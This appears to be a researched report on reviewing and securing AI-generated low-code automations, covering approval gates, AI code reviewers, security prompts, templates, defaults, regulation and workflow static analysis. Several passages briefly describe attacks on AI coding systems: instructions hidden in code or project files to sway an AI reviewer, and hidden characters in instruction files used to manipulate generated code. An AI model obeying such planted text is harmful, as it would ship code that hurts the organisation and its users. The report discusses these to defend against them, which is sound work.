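*Low-Code Paradox in DevOps* (Akbar, Rafi and Khan, 2026) is an interview study of DevOps, a way of working in which the people who build software and the people who run it cooperate closely and automate much of the testing and release. The researchers invited 25 IT professionals, and 12 accepted. The 12 worked in Finland, Spain and China as developers, systems analysts and in various management roles. Each video interview took about 40 minutes. The researchers used grounded theory, which draws themes from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

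The participants thought low-code platforms were useful for automating tasks but worried about control. One developer called low-code in this setting "a double-edge sword". An operations manager mentioned poor configuration and "lack of visibility in terms of looking into resources". A project manager said unauthorised tools sometimes cause serious damage. A systems analyst at a bank wanted automated security scans and reliable reports, which would help companies trust the platforms.

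Akbar and colleagues recommend giving low-code applications the same security reviews and penetration tests (simulated attacks) as any other software. They also recommend test environments, controlled releases, minimal permissions and audit logs. These measures are sensible, but the paper bases most of them on other publications and doesn't report how many participants supported each one.

The study is also weak evidence about AI-written automations because the interviews did not cover them. Four of the 12 participants listed only tools for testing and releasing conventional software. Five listed App Maker, which may be the Google product that closed in January 2021. The interviews show that experienced staff see a lack of visibility as a problem, but not how often an unreviewed automation causes harm.

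*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), another interview study, found that rules for using AI differ most by sector. One bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system. Companies without an outside regulator had to write their own rules, and one participant's employer was still rushing to do so after nearly everyone had started using AI. Even the bank's policy might not cover the inactive-user workflow, which contains no AI once live, depending on how the policy defines an AI system.

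### Which automations need a specialist?

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised anyone who uses or oversees vibe coding in an organisation to increase review, testing and approval requirements as the risk rises. Its guidance counts secrets, personal information and support for critical infrastructure as signs of higher risk.

Zeltser would sort apps by the data and infrastructure they use. Bargury would add a second review when outside companies are involved. In Bargury's example, an employee sets up an automation to share harmless files with a vendor. When a sensitive file ends up in the same place, the automation sends that too, whereas a person would probably not have sent it.

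None of these sources sets exact thresholds. Together with the incidents described earlier, they suggest four questions.

| Question | Specialist usually unnecessary | Reason to involve a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| What data can it read? | Public or routine work data | Personal, financial or secret data, even if the task doesn't need it |
| How far does it reach? | The builder's own records, or a small team's | A shared table, thousands of records at once, or people outside the organisation |
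| Whose permissions does it use? | The current user's, or a service account limited to the task | The system user's, an administrator's, or the builder's own login on behalf of others |
| Can somebody undo its effects? | Yes, quickly | No, as with payments, disclosures and some deletions |

One answer in the last column should be enough to send an automation to a specialist, because averaging the answers would hide the danger. The leave-balance app, for example, changes no data, but if it shows someone's salary to a colleague, nobody can undo the disclosure.

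The four questions put three automations from earlier sections at different levels.

| Automation | Main facts | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about late approvals | Reads due dates and approvers' names. Sends internal email from a limited service account. An error means a few unwanted messages. | Automatic checks and the requester's own test |
| Reassignment of a departed employee's incidents | Changes a table that the whole IT department uses. Some incidents are confidential. Restoring the old assignees is possible if the platform has kept them, but slow. | A specialist who knows the platform |
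| Leave-balance app that uses a payroll analyst's login | Open to every employee. The login can also read salaries. Nobody can undo a disclosure. | Security and data protection specialists |

These levels depend on the design. If the reassignment workflow ran as the system user, a security specialist should review it too. If the leave app connected as each employee to a database with row-level security, it would need much less scrutiny. Because changing one setting can move an automation up a level, any change to its table, connector or run-as identity should prompt a new classification.

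The requester shouldn't be the only one to classify the automation. The payroll analyst may not remember that the login also opens the salary table. A platform can read the tables, connectors and identity from the stored definition, but a person usually has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

### Does strict approval prevent harm, or drive staff elsewhere?

An approval gate guarantees someone other than the requester a chance to object. Bargury argues that a little friction makes people think, and that a person who creates automations by chatting can easily produce many without considering the consequences. Some support comes from conventional programming, where Yang and colleagues cite research linking wider participation in code review to fewer defects after release. That is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run teams tend to have both wider participation and fewer defects.

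Zeltser, by contrast, argues that gates don't work when non-developers build apps outside the traditional process, and cites two earlier changes. When employees began subscribing to online software without asking IT, security teams that didn't adapt lost track of what their companies were using. At the online marketplace Etsy, programmers released code dozens of times a day, and the security team found that the same speed let them fix flaws in minutes. But Etsy's programmers could repair their own code, while a citizen developer who can't read the automation will find it much harder to fix a mistake quickly.

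No published study appears to measure how much harm approval prevents on low-code platforms, or how many employees switch to unapproved tools because approval takes too long. Retool's 60% figure can't be used to estimate the second number because it doesn't show why people built outside IT oversight. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which automated review was associated with longer average completion times. That suggests even automated review can slow work down, but not that anyone bypassed it.

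Bargury and Zeltser disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bargury also warns that people will find ways around heavy controls, and wants selective review. Zeltser wants security or IT experts to work with employees whose apps handle sensitive data. Both would presumably let the reminder through and stop the leave app. A short delay seems reasonable for the reassignment workflow, because a faulty filter could affect years of records and a specialist has only four parts to read.

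How strict a company can be also depends on what an unapproved tool could reach. Zeltser points out that the company controls the logins to its own data, so it can issue credentials with limited access no matter where the app runs. An impatient employee could still paste a spreadsheet into an outside service, but couldn't connect that service to the whole payroll database.

### How many faults do AI reviewers miss?

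If people can't read every change, an AI could read them first. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The researchers gave the AI reviewer the change and the surrounding project but didn't tell it that a bug existed.

On the open-source changes, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, and 64.2% of those that ordinary review had missed and that were discovered only afterwards.

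Reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code, partly because more of its bugs couldn't be recognised from the change alone. A company's low-code installation also has its own tables, roles and customs, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to how reviewers would do there. The reviewers sometimes believed misleading descriptions of a change. If an AI writes both the automation and its summary, an error in the summary could mislead the reviewer.

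Other tests give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects, and that the commercial product Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and models, so the gap between them doesn't show that reviewers got worse.

The most realistic test of how well models find security flaws comes from Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used vulnerabilities the company had found and fixed in its own software. They asked three models either to review the change that had introduced a flaw or to search the code where it already existed.

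| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change (%) | Flaws found when searching the code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 36.7 |

There were only 40 changes and 49 searches, and newer models would probably do better. The records of what the models did are more informative than the scores. In 12 of the 40 reviews, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. Most of these reviews involved small changes, such as one altered parameter or an edited configuration file. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say that permission flaws most often enter unseen through such changes. Switching a workflow from the current user to the system user is a change of this kind.

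In another case, Sonnet 4.6 noticed code that skipped a permission check but described it only as an unconventional style. GPT-5.5 worked out from the same code that a stranger could act on behalf of any user. The models' instructions to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a doubtful one may have contributed to Sonnet 4.6 not reporting the code as a security problem.

### False alarms

Airbnb didn't count false alarms in its test. An office worker who can't read the code has no good way to tell a false alarm from a real one, and may learn to ignore all alarms.

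Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, reported that models often reject correct programs, especially when asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. The effect now looks much smaller. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that dozens of programs labelled correct were faulty. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs.

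If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, a reviewer that explains and fixes would, at Farrag's rates, flag nearly all 10 plus about five correct ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. The developer would also get about nine fixes that pass the tests.

These programs were short, and each had a written requirement. A reviewer given only the one-sentence request for the inactive-user workflow can't know whether closed incidents should move, any more than the writer could. Security flaws in larger code are also harder to judge. The detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) caught 82.7% of vulnerabilities, but it also flagged 86 of 102 samples whose flaw had been repaired, so a flag was almost no help in distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code.

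### When the same model writes and reviews

Two reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of faults, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when their misses are independent, but the full 30% when they have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family have nearly the same blind spots because they learned from much the same data. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

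*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 10 models rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or straight after producing them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.99 at separating working code from failing code in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when they rated their own code in the same response that contained it. In one experiment, the models became five times as likely to approve code that carried out malicious instructions hidden in a project.

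Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from the code's position in the conversation, which suggests that starting a new session for the review would be an easy remedy. But Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little benefit from a new session alone, so the evidence for this remedy is mixed.

Song's main experiment used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while pairing one of its reviews with one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to discard a batch of records of uncertain origin. Using a different model is still reasonable when it costs no more.

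*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection. It concedes that models from one family may share blind spots, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. Its main safeguard against missed faults is to require several different agents to agree. But agents can also agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* describes more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to attack the claim, that unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL before a single practical test showed that it did not exist.

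An AI reviewer can reasonably serve as the only extra reader for the late-approval reminder. For the leave app, it should assist a specialist who still makes the decision. That help has limits. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

### What official guidance advises

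The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says the user is responsible for directing the work and validating the results, but acknowledges that secure, production-ready code takes technical expertise. A citizen developer can satisfy both points only by involving someone with that expertise.

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote on 24 March 2026 that AI-generated code poses intolerable risks for many organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He also saw large productivity gains for experienced developers. The agency's head, Richard Horne, wants makers of AI coding tools to train their products from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities. The Record reports that the agency thinks companies may build "bespoke enough" software themselves instead of subscribing to it, but warns that such code can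 be unreliable and hard to maintain.

The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations review or analyse code for vulnerabilities, whoever wrote it. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, passes on similar advice from experts, who recommend documenting how AI generated the code, testing its security and having users review it.

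All of this is advice, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But if a regulator later examines whether an organisation's precautions were reasonable, having ignored the advice may count against it.

### Which duties are binding?

Binding duties mostly depend on what an automation does, and seldom on whether AI wrote it.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it can mean for an automation |
|---|---|---|
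| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Companies listed in the United States | Control over changes to automations that feed the accounts |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Banks and other financial firms | Testing and approval, even for software built outside the IT department |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | Security suited to the risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Businesses that put digital products on the market | Usually nothing, if the automation stays inside the company |
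| AI Act (EU) | Providers and users of AI systems | Duties if a model makes certain decisions while the automation runs |

Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. The Act has no rule about low-code platforms, but auditors commonly check that somebody authorised and tested changes to the programs that produce the financial figures. A workflow that copies orders into the accounting system could fall under those checks. If one administrator wrote, approved and deployed it, the company would have trouble showing that its control over program changes worked.

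Banks have long faced expectations about "end-user computing", the spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves. The Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data call for policies and controls over such tools. Supervisors assess large banks against these principles, though they are not law. The EU's rules are binding and go further, requiring financial firms to record, test and approve changes. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request and carry it out, which would be hard to reconcile with ServiceNow's one-person route.

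Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the employer is normally the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The employer must assess the impact of a use beforehand if it is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. If colleagues could read each other's salaries through the leave app, that would be a personal data breach even if nobody outside the company saw them.

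According to Lawfare, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to follow secure-by-design principles when developing products. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. A workflow that a company uses only internally is not on the market, but the Act could apply if the company sold it as a product.

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs. The inactive-user workflow follows fixed steps, so it probably falls outside the definition even though a model wrote it. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, which could cover the version in which a model picks the best-placed colleague for each incident. Once the high-risk duties apply, an employer using such a system would have to inform the affected workers and have competent people oversee it.

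### Who answers for the harm?

The organisation that runs the automation will usually be accountable to outsiders. Under EU data protection law, people can claim compensation from the controller, which can't avoid liability by blaming a model. The controller may try to recover the money from the vendor, but vendors tend to make the customer responsible for checking, as ServiceNow and Lovable do.

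Responsibility is easier to lose track of inside the organisation. TechTarget warns that it becomes less clear who wrote the code, and therefore who is responsible for it, and that nobody may know how to fix it when it breaks. *SDAD* (2026) proposes asking who specified the code and who reviewed it, whether someone used a programmer's tool or a low-code platform, because unreviewed logic carries the same risk in both.

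An approval record can list those names and whoever will own the automation once it is live. If an AI did the review, the record should name the person who accepted its verdict. For the leave app, the record would list the payroll analyst as the requester, and also the specialist who allowed every employee to use the analyst's login.

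## Can the AI be made to write safer automations from the start?

A specialist reviewing the leave app will find fewer problems if the AI never builds it around the payroll analyst's login. Organisations can influence what the AI writes by adding security instructions to every request, restricting the AI to approved templates or components, or changing the platform's defaults.

Instructions to the model are easy to add, and in the largest experiment they reduced scanner-reported problems by about a third. Templates and defaults are probably more dependable because they don't rely on the model following instructions, but researchers have measured them less. None of these measures can supply a company rule that nobody has stated. Most of the evidence comes from web applications, Python programs and invoices, and only one of the studies below tested workflows on a company platform.

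### One paragraph of security requirements

For the experiment in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Darko Andročec of the University of Zagreb wrote 100 specifications for web applications, ranging from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several user roles. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, for a total of 400 builds.

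One prompt contained the specification and asked for a runnable application. The other added only a paragraph of mandatory security requirements, which was the same every time. Among other things, the agent had to check all user input, store passwords only in scrambled form, let users act only on their own data and keep secrets out of the code. Nobody edited the results. Scanners then examined the code and probed the running applications. After Andročec set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained.

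With the paragraph, there were about 35% fewer findings per application, after adjusting for the agent, the programming language and the complexity of the application (incidence-rate ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.71). The true reduction is probably between 29% and 40%. Both agents improved by about the same amount.

| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
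| High-severity findings in the generated code, all applications | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about installed packages, all applications | 198 | 344 |
| Average packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Average packages declared per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |

These are scanner reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities, but the comparison between prompts is still useful because every application went through the same scanners. The pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), did include a manual review, which confirmed 51 findings without the security requirements and 24 with them, but 12 programs are too few to establish an effect.

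The reduction may not carry over to low-code automations. Most of it involved missing security headers (instructions that a website sends to the browser), cookie settings and overly detailed error messages, which a low-code platform normally handles itself. Scanners also have no information about who is supposed to see which records, so the experiment provides little evidence about broken access control, the more likely danger in a workflow.

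### The packages that came with it

As a side effect, the number of declared dependencies roughly doubled. A dependency is a ready-made package of other people's code that an application needs in order to run. A public database lists advisories about flaws found in these packages, and the scanners reported those advisories too. High-severity advisories rose from 198 to 344, even though high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half.

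Agents treated the required protections as features to build. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts. In each pair, one application was built with a paragraph requiring protections and the other without it. A login or session package appeared in 36 of the 38 applications built with the paragraph, compared with 17 of the 38 built without it.

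All the advisories that came with newly added packages were due to three packages, which store sessions, scramble passwords and connect to a database. The flaws were in build tools that these packages bring with them, and other packages do the same jobs without those tools. Among the applications Andročec compared, the 12 that used only such alternatives had no high-severity advisories, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each.

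Andročec therefore recommends that the instructions name the packages as well as the protections. This seems sensible, but it is untested, and Andročec drew up the two lists of packages after seeing which ones caused trouble. A count of advisories also overstates the danger, because an application may never use the flawed part of a package. An approved list would be a simple precaution for an office script that installs packages, but a workflow made only of standard steps doesn't install any.

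### Which instructions work?

Other tests of security instructions have had mixed results. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, adding security instructions more than halved the rate at which known flaws recurred. But in *Broken by Default* (2026), a general request for secure, production-ready code lowered the average vulnerability rate of five models only from 64.8% to 60.8%. That test used 50 prompts and models as old as GPT-4o, and the request helped least with memory allocation flaws, which rarely arise in low-code work.

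Short reminders may contain too little information to help. Zhao and colleagues told agents to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", and Andročec notes that such hints made almost no difference in their tests. The task also matters. Zhao and colleagues' agents were changing existing projects, while Andročec's were building from scratch and still had every default to choose.

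Good examples may also help, because agents tend to match the security of similar code nearby. Sun and colleagues found that agents do this without being told to, but that examples guarding against unrelated flaws had small and inconsistent effects. A company that wants safe business rules may therefore get more from giving the agent a few well-written examples of the same kind of rule than from a long list of principles.

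An organisation can also give the agent security requirements selected for each task. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested a tool that matches the words of a task with a manual of security requirements and gives the agent those that seem to apply. On 59 Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% with the tool. On 28 tasks to build the server side of a web application, the share of working solutions that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but that difference could be due to chance.

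Despite the gain in security, the number of web-task solutions that both worked and withstood the attacks rose only from 17 to 18 of 28, because some of the stricter code failed the tests of ordinary use. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". An office worker could run into the same problem if a secure automation rejected data that the company has used for years. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the tool, so an independent test would be useful.

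According to Farinha, a model may write insecure code because it can't build a protection or because it doesn't know the task requires one. Instructions mainly help with the second problem, and only if they mention the protection. In one web task, none of the 41 requirements the tool supplied concerned text patterns that take too long to process, and the application failed the test for such patterns with or without the requirements.

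### Adding the instructions for everyone

Citizen developers will rarely know to ask for any of this, and even programmers seldom do. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 files of standing instructions for coding agents, only 14.8% of which mentioned security.

A platform can add instructions to every user's request. According to ServiceNow's *Governance for agentic development*, administrators can write rules that Build Agent loads into every session. Retool's *Manage app building agent context* describes a similar feature that covers every app an organisation builds with Retool's new app builder. The company logs each change to the instructions and lets administrators restore earlier versions. Salesforce's *Streamline AI Code Generation with Customization Rules* (2025) includes an example rule that makes all generated database operations respect the current user's permissions,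 without the developer having to ask.

Vendors don't promise that the model will follow instructions. Replit's *Agent Customization* says that "strict requirements aren't guaranteed" and that agents follow short, specific instructions more reliably. ServiceNow says Build Agent creates access rules without being prompted, but tells customers to review any app that contains scripts or business rules.

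A bad rule in the shared instructions affects everything the organisation builds from then on, whether an administrator wrote it or an attacker inserted it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that people have already used hidden characters in instruction files to manipulate generated code. It recommends reviewing these files like source code and repeating security-critical tests whenever the model changes, since an update can make a safe procedure unsafe.

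### Compiled AI

A template leaves the model fewer decisions to get wrong. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model fills in part of an approved template once, and ordinary code does the work from then on. Most of the researchers work at the company XY.AI Labs, and they designed the system mainly for health-care administration.

The process starts with a structured specification of the workflow. The system picks a template that already handles routine matters such as checking input or saving progress, and adds tested modules for jobs such as reading a database. The model writes only the logic specific to this workflow, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The assembled program then goes through four checks:

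1. A security scan looks for dangerous code and exposed secrets.
2. Other tools check the syntax and data types.
3. The program runs on test data in an isolated environment.
4. The system compares the program's output with answers known to be correct.

If a check fails, the model tries again with the error message in front of it. A program that passes goes live.

A template for the inactive-user workflow could set in advance which identity it runs as and how it updates records, leaving the model to write only the search for incidents. A mistake in the search could still move the wrong incidents, but the model could not give the workflow an administrator's access.

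Trooskens and colleagues first tested the system on 400 tasks from a public benchmark, in which a program has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. It completed 384 of them (96%), and the other 16 failed before deployment. Generating the code used 9,600 tokens, the units in which vendors charge for text, while asking a model to do the job used 552 tokens each time. The two approaches therefore used about the same number of tokens after 17 uses, and beyond that the generated code used fewer. The compiled programs also gave the same output every time, whereas a model asked to do the job anew each time did so in 95% of cases.

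The second test, on 5,680 invoices, was harder for fixed code. Programs that only searched for patterns in the text extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. The researchers then let the code call a model to read each invoice, with the prompt and answer format fixed in advance. This version extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as a model handling the whole job. The finished workflow used AI only to read the invoices, and fixed code still controlled the order of the steps.

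Fixed code around a model can catch impossible answers but not plausible wrong ones. In the researchers' example, a model reads a patient's chart and fixed rules decide whether insurance will cover a drug. If the model reports a blood-sugar value below 3 or above 20, the code sends it to a person. But some patients qualify only with a body mass index of at least 30. If the model misread 31 as 29, the code would accept the number and refuse coverage.

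The security scan caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. Missing a quarter of the vulnerable programs is a substantial failure rate for a final check, though 20 programs are too few to estimate that rate well.

The most serious limit for office use is that the system needs a structured specification and a set of correct answers to start with, and an office worker who types one sentence has neither. Without the answers, the most useful check cannot run. In the benchmark test, all the programs passed the syntax check and ran without an error, including the 16 that gave wrong results, and only the comparison with known answers exposed those 16. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on users to specify their workflows accurately, and that users often need several attempts.

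### Vetted components

Chaves and colleagues built something similar for Digibee's customers. One model plans the workflow using connectors from the platform's catalogue, a smaller model fills in each step, and about twenty fixed routines correct the structure. If a model later changes the workflow, the builder keeps the change only if no measured fault gets worse. On the cases used during development, the builder cost 74% less per workflow in November 2026 than the one it replaced.

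Limiting the AI to a catalogue prevents invented steps and connections to unapproved services. It didn't make the workflows more faithful to their specifications, though, as an AI judge found no difference between the old and new builders in how many of the stated rules the workflows carried out. Having a model criticise the plan and the draft did seem to help. In the October tests, the score for following stated rules was 0.149 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers switched this criticism off.

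### Secure defaults

Defaults matter most when nobody makes a choice, as the Power Apps exposure in 2021 showed. Code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, used to ignore the current user's permissions on objects and fields unless the programmer asked for them. Salesforce changed that in its Summer '26 release, and its *Apex Security and Sharing Model* explains that code written for API version 67.0 or later applies those permissions by default. If a model leaves permission checks out of its code, the automation will now usually show too little data instead of too much.

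Salesforce's *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights* notes that triggers, the Apex code that runs when a record changes, still bypass the user's permissions. Triggers are Salesforce's closest equivalent to a ServiceNow business rule. Separate code that a trigger calls may follow the new defaults, so a reviewer has to check both the trigger and the code it calls. Programmers can also opt out of the defaults for a single query, and a model can do the same to get rid of a permission error.

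Safe defaults can also cause mistakes that are easy to miss. For example, if a clerk can see only half of a departed employee's incidents, an automation running with the clerk's permissions may reassign only those and appear to have finished.

Other defaults limit what code can reach. In version 2.0, n8n began running its code steps in an isolated environment and disabled steps that can run arbitrary commands. It also blocked code steps from reading environment variables, a common place to keep passwords and keys. These changes limit the damage from bad code but don't make the code correct.

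### What each measure prevents

| Measure | What it can prevent | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | Forgetting a general protection, such as checking input | The model ignores the instruction or adds features nobody needs |
| Templates | Errors in whatever the template fixes, such as the run-as identity | The logic that the model fills in is wrong |
| Vetted components | Invented steps and unapproved connections | An approved email connector sends data to the wrong people |
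| Secure defaults | Harm from a setting that nobody considered | The code opts out, or the default doesn't cover that kind of code |

When a platform can enforce a protection through a template or a default, that is better than instructing the model to include it. Instructions are most useful for protections that are hard to build in, such as leaving personal details out of an email.

### Rules that nobody stated

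Experts can write general protections once because nearly every automation needs them, but the right way to handle closed incidents depends on the company. One company may want the manager's name on every old ticket, while another may have to keep the original name for an audit. The AI can build either version from the same template and approved components, with the same safe permissions. It has to guess which version the company wants unless the company has recorded its preference somewhere the AI can read.

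A company can state some of its rules in advance. For example, a shared instruction could forbid assigning a confidential incident to anyone who can't already read it. If the model followed this rule, it would protect the complaint about the manager, but only because someone had anticipated such a case.

A template can also make the requester settle certain details before the platform builds the workflow, such as whether to reassign only open incidents or all incidents. But the template's designer has to foresee the question, and a requester in a hurry may pick "all" without knowing how many old tickets that includes.

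## What does mandatory static analysis catch, and what does it miss?

A requester in a hurry may pick "all" without anyone noticing, but a platform can inspect every automation before it goes live, regardless of what the requester knew or forgot. Static analysis suits these inspections because it needs no test data and doesn't run the automation. It is mandatory if the requester can't skip it.

Static analysis is good at finding faults that break a general rule, such as a loop with no way out. APSIS, a research tool for workflows, found 84% of the bugs in its benchmark. But a scanner will miss a valid choice that the company didn't want unless somebody has written a rule about it. And where most automations are sound, many alarms will be false. The studies tested workflows for coordinating AI agents or releasing software, not business rules or workflows on company platforms.

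### How a scanner reads a script

A scanner first turns the script into a syntax tree showing which words are commands, which are values and how they fit together. The linter check, one of the types in ServiceNow's *Scan checks*, builds such a tree from the code in a record so that a rule can examine it.

The simplest rules look for patterns, such as a password written into the code or a command that runs text as a program. These rules are fast, and it is easy to see why one raised an alarm. However, they usually can't distinguish text that came from the programmer from text that came from a stranger.

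To find that out, the scanner has to trace the data. Suppose a business rule runs whenever somebody files an incident, and searches for earlier incidents with the same title. The scanner would work roughly like this:

1. It marks the title as untrusted, because anybody who can file an incident can write one. The title is a "source".
2. It follows the title through the script, into a variable and then into a longer piece of text.
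3. It looks for "sinks", which are operations where untrusted text could do harm. The database search is one.
4. It checks whether any step on the way makes the text safe, for instance by passing it to the database purely as a value.
5. If the title reaches the search without such a step, the scanner raises an alarm and shows the path.

This kind of tracing dominates the research. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 169 traced data and 40 matched patterns. Most of the analysers were for C, C++ or Java. Only 15 supported JavaScript, the language of ServiceNow's business rules, and six supported Python.

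A scanner has to approximate because it doesn't run the code. If a script puts one untrusted item into a list, the scanner may treat the whole list as untrusted and raise false alarms. It can also miss code that a script loads or assembles only while running. Nearly all the analysers had hard-coded rules, so an organisation couldn't easily add its own.

Only 11.8% of the papers reported finding an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% reported one that the software's developers had confirmed or that had received an official vulnerability number. These figures are a reason to check a scanner's finding before treating it as a real vulnerability, but they are not accuracy rates, because researchers may not have tried to exploit what they found.

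### How a scanner reads a workflow

Each step in a workflow can be correct while the connections between steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues built APSIS, which they described in November 2026, to find these faults before the workflow runs.

APSIS converts a workflow into a graph of its steps, the links that carry data or decide what runs next, and the shared state, meaning named places where several steps can read and write. It also labels how the parts behave, for example that an input is mandatory, or that when two steps write to the same place, the later write replaces the earlier one. The tool then compares the graph with 12 fault patterns and identifies the step or link responsible for each fault it finds. This takes a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow.

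One example is a research workflow whose "verify" step always sends the work back to the "analyse" step, so the workflow never finishes. Each step looks fine alone, but in the graph they form a loop with no link to the end. In a real incident, a loop like this ran up a bill of $47,000 on a job that should have cost less than $50.

The labels are needed to catch faults that the links don't show. Suppose two branches of a workflow each summarise half of the week's incidents and save the result in the same field at the same moment. The diagram shows two arrows leading to one field, which may be what the builder wanted. Both summaries survive only if the platform merges them instead of keeping one. APSIS found this fault in an example workflow that NVIDIA published for developers. The fault caused trouble only when a batch was large enough for two branches to finish together, so a small trial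 run would have passed.

### Six kinds of workflow bug

Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building AI workflows. Some of the frameworks are for programmers, while others, such as Flowise and Langflow, let people draw the workflow. The researchers excluded problems with configuration, the computing environment or the quality of the AI model, which left 783 workflow bugs. They based their six categories on 31 of the reports.

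| Category | What goes wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never receives what it needs to start, or a loop never ends | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Broken data handoffs | A step receives data of a type it doesn't accept | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Misrouted dispatch | A branch leads to a missing step or a dead end | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data or read it too early | 0.93 | 0.81 |
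| Unwired subflows | A workflow inside another one never receives a required input | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has tools that its role shouldn't have, or a request for human approval comes at the wrong point | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The last two columns show APSIS's precision (the share of its alarms that were real faults) and recall (the share of real faults it found) for each category in a later test.

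Diagrams help requesters notice a missing branch or a swapped arrow, but about three quarters of the 783 bugs could not be seen in the diagram alone.

Several of the categories don't apply to the inactive-user workflow because it has no parallel branches or nested workflow. APSIS's patterns would probably not flag anything in it, because collecting closed incidents along with open ones is a valid lookup.

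### How well APSIS did

The benchmark contains 135 real bugs from six of the frameworks, each with a fix that the framework's maintainers had accepted. APSIS examined the faulty and fixed versions of every workflow, 270 in all. Ideally, it would flag every faulty version and none of the fixed ones. Its precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.84. Its false-positive rate, the share of fixed workflows it flagged, was 0.08.

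The frameworks' own validators caught none of the 135 bugs. This is partly expected, because people seldom report a fault that the validator has already flagged. Still, the platform's acceptance of an automation was no evidence that it was free of these bugs. CodeQL, a widely used scanner for ordinary code, found 7% of the bugs, and 17% after the researchers extended it to read the graphs.

Chen and colleagues also asked three language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the workflows. The models found 77% to 88% of the bugs, about as many as APSIS, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the fixed workflows. When the models also had to name the right category of bug, recall fell to between 39% and 44%, so they often flagged faulty workflows for the wrong reason. Newer models may do better.

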